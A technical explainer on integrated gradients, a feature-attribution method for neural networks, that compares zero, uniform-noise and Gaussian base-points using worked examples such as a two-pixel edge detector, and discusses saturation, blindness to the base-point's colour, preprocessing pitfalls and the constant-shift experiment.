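# Zero, uniform and Gaussian base-points for integrated gradients

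## What integrated gradients computes and why it needs a base-point

Integrated gradients explains a single prediction of a neural network by dividing the number the network produced among the parts of the input. Each pixel of a photograph, or each column of a patient's record, receives a positive or negative share. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, text models and a network that screens drug molecules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), still describes it as the most widely used method of its family.

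Integrated gradients compares the input under study with a second input, which the user has to choose. Most papers call this second input the baseline or the reference, but *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2025) calls it the base-point. A different base-point can give a very different explanation for the same network, input and prediction.

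### Feature attribution

A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel or a patient's blood sugar. A network f turns a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into an output f(x), such as the probability that a photograph shows a camera. A feature attribution is a list of the same length whose i-th number is the contribution of feature i to that output. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

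This definition does not determine what the numbers should be. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is one prediction and as many unknowns as features, so infinitely many lists would fit. Researchers therefore specify properties that a good attribution should have and look for methods that satisfy them. An attribution also describes only the network. A large share for a patient's age means that the output depended on age, but it is not evidence that age causes the disease.

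### Saturation

In a linear model, each feature contributes its coefficient times its value. The natural substitute for the coefficient in a deep network is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. But the output may have levelled off, in which case the gradient is close to zero even for a feature that contributed to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise, so f(x) equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so any method that multiplies by that gradient gives x no credit. This problem is called saturation, which means that the output has flattened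 and the gradient is near zero even though the feature matters.

Large networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and scaled the brightness of each by a factor α from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). They tracked the score that Inception, an image classifier, gave its top label. The score flattened for all thirty images as α increased, and for most of them by α = 0.2. The raw scores and the activity of the intermediate layers flattened as well, so the cause is not only the softmax, the classifier's last step, which converts raw scores into probabilities and so has to level off near 1. Thirty images tested on one network is a small sample, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same early flattening in a later version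 of Inception.

The 2016 paper also gives an example in which Inception labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but the largest gradients lay to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the largest gradients were at pixels that were not needed for the prediction.

### The formula

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by collecting gradients along the whole way from the base-point x′ to the input x:

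IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line between the base-point x′ and the input x. If the base-point is a black image, this point is the photograph with its brightness scaled by α. The integral is the average gradient of the output with respect to feature i along that line, and xᵢ − x′ᵢ is how much feature i changes along it. Multiplying the two gives the change in output attributed to feature i.

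The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ comes from the chain rule and is the rate at which feature i changes as α grows. It also causes blindness, where a feature whose value equals its base-point value receives an attribution of exactly zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

In the one-variable example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the line passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise that the plain gradient missed. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) ran a controlled test that varied the saturation of small sequence-reading networks with known workings, and integrated gradients held up much better than the product of gradient and input.

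### Completeness

That the attribution came out equal to the rise is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The chain rule can be used to prove that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). If g(α) is the output at the point α of the way along the line, then g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g at α is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at that point. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. The proof requires the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as networks built from the usual components are.

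Completeness gives the attributions the same units as the output, so one can add them up and express the sums as percentages of the output. For one molecule in the 2017 paper, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the predicted activity and all other pairs contributed −3%.

Completeness holds for every base-point x′, so it cannot determine which one to use. It fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the base-point (0, 0), both features change by the same amount and play the same role in f, so each receives 1/2. From the base-point (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and both are correct, because each is measured from a different base-point.

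The other theory in the 2017 paper does not determine the base-point either. Gradients collected along any curve from x′ to x satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives equal attributions to two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values at both ends, which is a good reason to prefer the straight line wherever it starts. The starting point matters on real images. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients scored 0.156 on one ImageNet evaluation with a zero base-point and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input.

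### Computing the integral

For an ordinary network the integral has no usable closed form. Software replaces it with a Riemann sum, which takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, and the one-variable example gives 0 again. With m = 5 it gives 0.8, and with m = 101 about 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. By completeness, the attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′). Checking this takes almost no computation, and if the two disagree, more steps are needed.

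Some networks need more than 300 steps. The 2017 paper used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system that it describes as highly nonlinear. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), three language models needed about 500 and a fourth, Qwen, needed 1,000. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) settled on 128 for AlexNet, an older image classifier. The number of steps needed may also depend on the base-point. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, compared prompts with 128 base-points and used 512 steps for 123 of them but 2,048 for the other five.

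Using too few steps can make the total wrong, and Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that it also changes the values by which users rank the features. Checking the total can miss these changes, since errors in individual shares may cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports what looks like an example, though it credits pathways inside an image network rather than pixels. With a black image as the base-point, the gap in the total was below 1% even at the smallest number of steps. The lists of top-ranked pathways took more steps to settle. At 64 steps, they overlapped by more than 0.9 with the lists from 512 steps on the vast majority of images.

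### What a base-point has to be

The 2017 paper justifies comparing an input with a base-point by appealing to how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they imagine, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, use the analogy of a car's speed, which has no meaning until one has fixed what counts as standing still, and a base-point provides the same kind of reference for a prediction.

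A network cannot leave a feature out of its input. Integrated gradients borrows its mathematics from game theory, where a game can go on without one of its players. But an image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so the user has to represent a missing pixel by some value, and a pixel that is present could have that same value. The literature calls this the problem of missingness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example, in which a blood sugar of zero in a patient's record would mean a fatal level, not an unknown one.

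Sundararajan and colleagues set two requirements. One is that the base-point should have a near-zero score, meaning that f(x′) is close to 0. By completeness, the attributions then add up to roughly f(x), so they can be read as shares of the prediction itself rather than of a difference between two predictions. Running the network once on the base-point is enough to check its score. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of molecule-reading networks, justifies its all-zero base-point this way, reporting that every network predicts "no pattern" there. A near-zero score is not guaranteed, though. Cui and Fan fed a completely black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects, and it still returned boxes and class scores.

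A near-zero score is not enough, and the 2017 paper explains why with an adversarial example, an image altered very slightly to mislead a network. Suppose the prediction to explain is "elephant". A tiny, carefully designed perturbation can bring the elephant score of a microscope photograph to zero. The altered photograph then meets the score requirement for a base-point, but the difference x − x′ contains the outline of the microscope as well as that of the elephant. The attributions can therefore show artefacts that come from the base-point rather than the input.

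The base-point should therefore also contain no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a black image meets this requirement because it contains no objects, and that an image of pure noise does too, although black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word, and they defend this choice by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. We can measure whether a base-point's score is near zero, but whether black or noise contains no signal for a given network is a matter of judgement, and the disagreement about base-points starts there.

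### The three common base-points

Simpson and colleagues write down each of the usual choices in one line.

- The zero base-point is x′ = 0, the same vector for every input. It is a black image only if nobody has standardised the pixels, that is, shifted and rescaled them so that zero stands for average brightness.
- The uniform base-point draws every feature independently and evenly from its valid range: x′ᵢ ~ U(minᵢ, maxᵢ). For an image this is coloured static.
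- The Gaussian base-point is x′ = x + σv, with every vᵢ drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 1). It is the input plus noise, and σ sets how strong the noise is. The result has to stay within the valid range.

Only the Gaussian base-point depends on the input. The uniform and Gaussian base-points are random, so two runs on the same photograph can give different explanations. Users often average over many draws for this reason.

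A detector with two pixels is small enough to work all of this out by hand. Let each pixel take a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) · x₂

The detector responds to a very small edge, a dark pixel beside a bright one. Its output is 1 at the input (0, 1), where x₁ is black and x₂ is white, and 0 at the other three combinations of black and white. Both pixels matter at (0, 1), because changing either one to the opposite color drops the output to 0.

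## The zero base-point

The zero base-point is the usual choice. Sundararajan and colleagues used some form of it in every application in their 2017 paper, which covered photographs, retinal scans, questions, translations and molecules. For a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, the zero base-point is an all-black image, which is the subject of most of the dispute.

### The case for black

A black image contains no objects and is a valid input, since a camera could produce one with its lens cap on. It also usually meets the requirement of a near-zero score. This requirement is easy to meet because the softmax scores of an ImageNet classifier add up to 1 over 1,000 labels, so at most ten labels can reach 0.1 on any image.

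Cui and Fan defend black on more general grounds. They argue that people describing a picture implicitly compare it with an all-black one, because with any other reference they would first have to subtract that reference. They also address the problem that DETR draws boxes on a black image. Finding an input that produces a desired output is almost impossible, so they fix the input at black and treat the network's output there as the zero point. The attributions then explain the difference between the output for the picture and the output for black, which is all that completeness guarantees.

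Using black as the base-point also takes little computation and gives repeatable results. There is only one path, so two people who explain the same prediction with the same number of steps get the same numbers. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, used 50 steps per path and averaged over as many as 20 random-noise base-points. With 20 base-points, this requires 1,000 gradients, compared with 50 for black.

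The formula also suggests why black might give cleaner pictures of edges than noise, which Sundararajan and colleagues remark on without explaining. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the photograph itself when the base-point is black, and the photograph mixed with noise when the base-point is noise. If that is the reason, some of the cleanness comes from the photograph rather than the network.

### When zero reduces to input times gradient

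For one family of networks the zero base-point has a further advantage, which is that the integral disappears. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves this for nonnegatively homogeneous networks, in which multiplying the input by any α ≥ 0 multiplies the output by the same α:

f(αx) = α f(x)

Differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ and cancel α, and the gradient at αx turns out to equal the gradient at x. The points αx make up the line from the zero base-point to the input, so the gradient is the same all the way along. Its average is simply the gradient at the input, and

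IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

This is input × gradient, an earlier method that needs one gradient instead of hundreds. Saturation cannot distort it here, because the output of such a network changes linearly along the path instead of leveling off.

The proof also covers functions with f(αx) = αᵏ f(x) for some k ≥ 1. For these functions, the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ over α from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so each feature's share is its input × gradient divided by k. The function x₁x₂, which Sarpong and Commey used to show that the base-point matters, has k = 2. At (1, 1) both partial derivatives are 1, so each feature receives 1/2, which matches the integral.

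Ordinary image classifiers are not homogeneous, because each layer adds a constant, the bias, to its result. Removing the bias terms makes a classifier built from ReLUs and the usual pooling layers homogeneous. The 2021 paper compares three networks trained on ImageNet with and without bias terms. Top-five accuracy fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a variant of ResNet-50 when the bias terms were removed. With bias terms, input × gradient differed from integrated gradients by 79% to 98% on average. Without them, the difference was at most 1.2% and came from numerical error in the integral.

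The shortcut therefore requires training a network specifically for it. Such a network has a raw score of exactly 0 at the zero input, so it meets the near-zero requirement. The paper still warns that features close to zero will tend to receive low shares, which can be misleading.

### Blindness

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between its input and base-point values. The attribution is therefore zero when the two values are equal, and it shrinks in proportion to the difference when they are close. With a black base-point, a pixel of brightness 0.05 needs an average gradient twenty times that of a white pixel to receive the same attribution. Sarpong and Commey object that the attribution then conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

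The two-pixel edge detector f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) · x₂ shows how a black base-point can give zero attribution to a pixel that matters. At the input (0, 1), both pixels affect the output. The path from the base-point (0, 0) is (0, α), with α going from 0 to 1. Along this path, the gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 − x₁ = 1, and x₂ changes by 1, so the bright pixel's attribution is 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is −x₂, which averages −1/2, but x₁ does not change, so the dark pixel's attribution is −1/2 · 0 = 0.

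From the white base-point (1, 1), the path is (1 − α, 1). The gradient with respect to x₁ is −1 throughout and x₁ changes by −1, so the dark pixel receives 1. The value of x₂ stays at 1, so the bright pixel receives 0. The detector outputs 0 on both black and white, so both base-points meet the score requirement, and neither contains an edge. Both sets of shares add up to 1, but the two base-points lead to the entire output being attributed to different pixels.

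Every constant-colour base-point is thus blind to its own colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* has an interactive figure in which the reader picks a colour from a photograph as the base-point. Pixels of that colour drop out of the attribution map, even where they belong to the main object. In the same article, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. Goh and colleagues likewise found that maps from a zero base-point mostly missed dark objects. The pictures in the 2017 paper would not have shown the problem clearly, because Sundararajan and colleagues drew them by scaling the photograph's pixels by their attributions, which leaves a black pixel black whatever its attribution.

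Dark pixels are sometimes most of the evidence for a classification. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, the documentation page for the Alibi software library, gives the example of a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows day or night. With a black base-point, every black pixel in a night scene gets an attribution of zero, although the classifier probably relies on the darkness. The page calls a black base-point misleading for this task.

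### Does an unchanged pixel deserve a share?

Defenders of black do not consider its blindness to black pixels a fault. They argue that an attribution divides up a change in the output, and a pixel that is black in both the input and the base-point has not changed, so it should receive no share. One of the axioms behind integrated gradients has the same logic. It requires that if the input and the base-point differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero share. It sets no requirement for features that do not differ. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which is otherwise critical of black, concedes that blindness is central to what a base-point is, because nobody wants missing features to show up as important.

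The reply is sound if the base-point value means that the feature is absent. It does in the branch of economics that the mathematics comes from, where the function is the cost of a project and the inputs are the amounts that participants demand. The Aumann-Shapley method, which matches integrated gradients, divides the cost among the participants. Economists start from zero demand, and a participant who demands nothing is absent from the project and should pay nothing.

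A black pixel is not absent in this sense, because the network receives a brightness of 0 and can use it like any other brightness. In the two-pixel detector, turning the dark pixel white drops the output from 1 to 0. The dark pixel did contribute nothing to the rise in output from the black image to the input. But people who ask for an explanation usually want to know which pixels the prediction depends on, and 0 is the wrong answer for the dark pixel.

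Medicine has harder cases, because a disease can consist in something missing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal waves of muscle contraction have stopped. Zero does mean absence in these recordings, but the absence is evidence of disease, and xᵢ − x′ᵢ vanishes there. The paper's other example is the chest X-ray of a collapsed lung, in which the sign can be a missing lung boundary.

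To work as a base-point, zero would have to mean that the network has no information about the feature, not just that something in the world is absent. A brightness of 0 gives the network information, as does a blood sugar of 0.

### What zero means after preprocessing

Several software libraries use zero as the default base-point, so users can adopt it without thinking about the choice. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a guide to an explanation library for PyTorch, states that the base-point is zero if the user does not provide one. Alibi has the same default, and so does Xplique, according to DEEL's *integrated gradients*. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* advises users to choose the base-point carefully and lists black, white and the average of the two as common choices for images.

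The default is a zero in every position of the tensor, the array of numbers that the user hands over for explanation. Whether that is a black image depends on the preprocessing. Most ImageNet classifiers expect standardised pixels, and the usual recipe subtracts each colour channel's average over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation. For the red channel the usual average is 0.485 and the usual standard deviation 0.229, so a black pixel becomes

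(0 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ −2.12

After ImageNet standardisation, black becomes about −2.04 in the green channel and −1.80 in the blue. A tensor of zeros is then a uniform grey image, the mean colour of ImageNet. A user who standardises a photograph and accepts the library's default base-point gets this grey image, perhaps believing that it is black. To start from black, the user has to put a black image through the same preprocessing as the photograph.

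After standardising, the zero base-point is the average grey, so pixels near that grey receive almost nothing, while a black pixel has a factor of −2.12 in the red channel and can receive a large share. If the average brightness in the two-pixel detector example is 0.5, the zero tensor after standardising is the image (0.5, 0.5). Along the path from there to (0, 1), the gradient with respect to x₁ averages −3/4 and x₁ changes by −1/2, so the dark pixel receives 3/8. The gradient with respect to x₂ averages 3/4 and x₂ changes by 1/2, so the bright pixel also receives 3/8. The shares add up to 3/4 rather than 1 because the detector already outputs 1/4 on the grey image.

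Equal shares seem a better description of this detector than 0 and 1, but the shares are equal only because both pixels happen to be equally far from grey. Real test results can also depend on which image "zero" stands for. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports different ImageNet scores for a zero image and for an image of the channel averages.

Preprocessing also weakens part of Cui and Fan's defence. They argue that networks, like people, understand an image through the numerical values of its pixels, and that the implicit reference for those values is 0. In a network that takes standardised images, however, black is −2.12 and 0 is grey. The argument may still describe how people look at pictures, but it gives no reason to think that the network treats black as its starting point. Similarly, the theorem about homogeneous networks concerns the number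 0, which for standardised images is the grey picture, not the black one.

### The constant-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this dependence into an experiment. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, with pixels from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. The second network needed no training. It has the same weights, and only the biases in its first layer are different. If a unit in that layer computes wᵀx + b and every input shifts by m, then changing b to b − wᵀm cancels the shift:

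wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b

The two networks therefore have the same outputs and gradients for every digit, and both are 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should produce the same explanation for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

Integrated gradients failed the test with a vector of zeros as the base-point and passed it with a black image, meaning one filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value shifts with the data, from 0 to −1, so the difference between input and base-point stays the same. The vector of zeros does not shift, and in the second encoding 0 is the value of white, so the failure amounts to the change from a black base-point to a white one. Likewise, if one subtracts 1 from both pixels in the two-pixel detector and adjusts the function to match, the base-point (0, 0) denotes white, and all of the attribution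 moves from the bright pixel to the dark one.

The black base-point also failed under other shifts. Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of a checkered box to every digit and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The base-point was still a uniform image of the lowest value, so the difference between input and base-point contained the box, which then appeared in the attribution maps. Finally, they drew a cat by hand and computed the shift that would make input × gradient reproduce it for one particular digit. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Integrated gradients then showed the cat in the digit's attribution map with both the zero and the black base-points.

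The experiment refutes any rule that defines the base-point by its numerical values, such as "all zeros" or "the lowest value everywhere", but not the use of a black picture that goes through the same preprocessing as the input. Such a picture shifts with the data, so x′ becomes x′ + m. Then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, the gradients along the path are unchanged, and the attributions are the same under all of these shifts, including the cat.

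This fix works only if the user knows how the data was preprocessed. Kindermans and colleagues similarly note that normalising the data first would undo these particular shifts but not every possible transformation. They also observe that anyone would notice a cat on top of a digit, but a comparable distortion in an audio or language model could easily be missed.

### Black pixels and random networks

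Blindness can also distort studies that compare attribution maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produce explanations very similar to those of trained networks. If so, the explanations would contain little information about what a network had learned. Their tests included integrated gradients on MNIST with a black base-point. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to that paper, argued that the explanations appeared similar because Adebayo and colleagues had dropped the signs of the attributions and included pixels whose attributions are forced to zero by the black base-point.

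Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black base-point, integrated gradients gives these pixels an attribution of exactly zero in every network, trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues compared the attribution maps by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, and having many zeros in common raises the correlation. Sundararajan and Taly tested this effect on pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. When half of the entries were zero in both vectors, the correlation was already above 0.8.

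They then counted only the pixels that were not black, averaging over 50 images. The correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps fell sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, but levelled off at about 0.4. They attribute the remaining correlation to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which for a black base-point is the image itself. Both maps are therefore the same image multiplied by gradients, learned in one case and random in the other. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424 when the signs were ignored. With the signs kept, the correlation between the two networks' maps fell to 0.

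This is a good answer to the claim that integrated gradients ignores what the network has learned, though it covers only MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly add that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues say that their later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, addresses the concerns in the note.

The note is less convincing as a defence of black. For a typical digit, a black base-point sets almost four-fifths of the map to zero regardless of the network, and in the remaining fifth the sizes of the shares partly follow the brightness of the image. A map of absolute values will therefore look like the digit even if the network has learned nothing. The blank pixels may also matter. A network can tell a 3 from an 8 by the empty space on the left of the 3, where an 8 would have ink, but a black base-point gives that space no credit.

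### Black as an outlier

Another objection is that networks have rarely seen anything like a black image. Goh and colleagues call it "usually a statistical outlier" for pretrained classifiers and doubt that an explanation relative to such an implausible image is relevant. Geiger and colleagues raise the same objection to black images in medical imaging. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) lists artefacts among the consequences of a zero base-point far from the data.

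Sarpong and Commey describe how the damage would occur. The path from zero to the input begins outside the region that the training data cover. Training did not shape the gradients there, but the integral weights them the same as all the others. Early saturation makes this more serious. For most of the thirty photographs in the 2016 experiment, completeness implies that most of the total comes from images at less than a fifth of the original brightness.

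There is some evidence that networks behave differently on such images. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* multiplies ImageNet images by smaller and smaller factors, which moves them back along the path towards zero. The accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply. The version without bias terms necessarily kept its accuracy, because scaling the input of a homogeneous network scales the raw scores of all labels equally, without changing their order.

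But a dim photograph still has the shapes of the original, and the score levels off at a fifth of full brightness, which suggests that Inception could recognise most of those thirty images even when they were that dim. Goh and colleagues argue that black is too implausible to be a useful reference, but they do not measure how much this distorts the attributions. They also count uniform random noise as an outlier, and they suspect that no fixed base-point can suit every input and still stay close to the data.

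## The uniform base-point

A uniform base-point is coloured static, so it has no single colour to be blind to.

### How to build it

For a colour photograph the construction has five steps.

1. Find the valid range of each feature, which is usually 0 to 255, or 0 to 1 after rescaling.
2. Fix the seed of the random number generator, so that anyone can repeat the draw.
3. Draw one number for every pixel in every colour channel, independently of all the others and with every value in the range equally likely. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels needs 150,528 numbers.
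4. Put the resulting image through the same preprocessing as the photograph.
5. Run ordinary integrated gradients from that image.

In a worked example, Seldon explains a ResNet's predictions for photographs of cats, first with black images as base-points and then with uniform noise. The rest of the method stays the same, and completeness still holds, with f(x′) now the network's output on the noise.

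Skipping the fourth step produces a different base-point. After the usual ImageNet standardisation, red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25. Someone who draws numbers between 0 and 1 and feeds them straight to the network gets faint grey static, with red brightnesses covering only 0.485 to 0.714 of the full range from 0 to 1.

Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable, but there is no reason in the photograph or the network to prefer one seed over another. A user could even try seeds until one gives a map that looks convincing.

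### The case for noise

The main advantage of a noise base-point is that black pixels can receive credit, which they never do with a black base-point. This is possible because a black pixel differs from a random value by half the range on average.

Uniform noise also follows from treating every possible value of an unknown pixel as equally likely, a common way to represent ignorance. Of all distributions over a fixed range, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, which is information theory's measure of uncertainty. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* proposes a uniform base-point because it fits the requirement that a base-point be uninformative. Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise on similar grounds.

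*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a different reason for using uniform noise. It first considers a blurred copy of the photograph, in which each pixel is a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so that pixel may get less credit than one on an edge. Uniform noise avoids this bias towards fine detail because it does not depend on the photograph.

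Uniform noise also passes the constant-shift test, which a vector of zeros fails. The valid range shifts with the data, so the same seed gives a base-point shifted by the same amount.

Uniform noise does not treat all colours entirely alike, though. For a pixel of brightness x between 0 and 1, the average distance to a uniform draw is (x² + (1 − x)²)/2. This is 1/2 for black and white but only 1/4 for the middle grey, which puts mid-grey pixels at a disadvantage. "Equally likely" also depends on the scale. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so values spread evenly from 0 to 255 do not correspond to evenly spread amounts of light.

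### One draw scatters the blindness

A random value can still match or nearly match the input's value, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that such pixels will be missing from the map. With 256 levels, each of the 150,528 values in the photograph has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the base-point exactly. About 588 of them should receive an attribution of exactly zero, regardless of how the network uses them. If we ignore the ends of the range, 11 of the 256 levels lie within five levels of a given value, so about 6,470 values, or 4.3%, should be that close to the base-point.

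Few pixels lose credit in all three channels, however. The chance that all three lie within five levels of the base-point is (11/256)³, or about four of the 50,176 pixels. Most maps combine the channels, so the other pixels keep some of their credit. On a typical MNIST digit, a black base-point gives zero credit to about 600 of the 784 pixels, while a uniform one should do so for about three.

The draw scales every attribution by a random distance, and near-matches are only the extreme case. If two neighbouring pixels on a white wall both have brightness 0.8 and their base-point values are 0.79 and 0.1, the factors xᵢ − x′ᵢ are 0.01 and 0.7. If their average gradients are equal, the second pixel receives seventy times as much attribution as the first. This may partly explain why Simpson and colleagues think their example maps from uniform base-points look like random noise.

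The two-pixel edge detector f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) · x₂ shows how much a single draw can matter. Let the base-point be (u₁, u₂) and the input (0, 1) as before. Along the path, x₁ falls from u₁ to 0 and x₂ rises from u₂ to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is −x₂, which averages −(1 + u₂)/2, and x₁ changes by −u₁. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 − x₁, which averages 1 − u₁/2, and x₂ changes by 1 − u₂. Therefore

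IG₁ = u₁(1 + u₂)/2

IG₂ = (1 − u₂)(1 − u₁/2)

The table gives the attributions for three possible draws.

| Base-point (u₁, u₂) | Output f(x′) | Dark pixel, IG₁ | Bright pixel, IG₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.6) | 0.588 | 0.016 | 0.396 | 0.412 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.990 |
| (0.04, 0.05) | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.931 | 0.952 |

The bright pixel appears to matter 25 times as much as the dark one when the base-point is (0.02, 0.6), but the two matter equally when it is (0.9, 0.1). The prediction and the detector are the same in both cases, and each pair of attributions is correct for its base-point.

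The draw (0.02, 0.6) also fails the near-zero requirement, because it is a weak edge and the detector outputs 0.588 for it. Only about a third of possible draws give this detector an output below 0.1. Rejecting the others would not be enough, because a draw with a low output can still be nearly black. One example is (0.04, 0.05), whose attributions are close to the 0 and 1 that a black image gives.

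### Static and photographs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so one pixel gives a network most of the information in the pixels next to it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives this as a reason to doubt any base-point whose pixels are drawn independently. In uniform noise, a pixel carries no information about its neighbours, and two adjacent values differ on average by a third of the range, or 85 levels out of 255.

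This weakens the argument from ignorance. If one pixel of a photograph is missing and its neighbours are visible, some values are much more likely than others. If the whole photograph is missing, drawing each pixel independently and uniformly makes every possible image equally likely, and almost all possible images are static. So the uniform distribution is a fair way to express ignorance about one pixel in isolation, but for a whole image it implies that neighbouring pixels are unrelated, which is false of photographs.

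Researchers who study off-distribution inputs use images of uniform noise as a standard example. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) tests detectors of such inputs on 10,000 of these images, drawing each colour value of every pixel independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Apart from the image size, the uniform base-point is generated the same way.

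The static also remains in the picture for much of the path. The point at α is αx + (1 − α)x′, a faded photograph combined with faded static. A uniform draw has a standard deviation of about 0.289 of the range, or 74 levels. This falls to 37 levels halfway along the path and 7 at α = 0.9. Unlike the dim photographs on the path from black, these images cover the original's shapes with a texture that is rare in the training data. How much this distorts the attributions depends on where along the path the score rises, which can differ between networks.

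### What classifiers output on noise

A classifier has to divide its probability among its labels even when the image is static that means nothing to a person, and it may assign most of that probability to one label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed noise to several classifiers and recorded the probability of the top label. For a small network trained on MNIST, it averaged 83% on uniform noise and 91% on Gaussian noise. For larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 labels, it averaged 77% on Gaussian noise. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) found that an ordinary MNIST network assigned some digit a probability above 0.5 for most random images.

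A network can still distinguish noise from digits despite these high probabilities. In the 2016 experiment, a randomly chosen digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen image of uniform noise about 99% of the time. This difference is useful for detecting noise, but it does not make noise a neutral base-point, because the output at a neutral base-point has to be low in itself.

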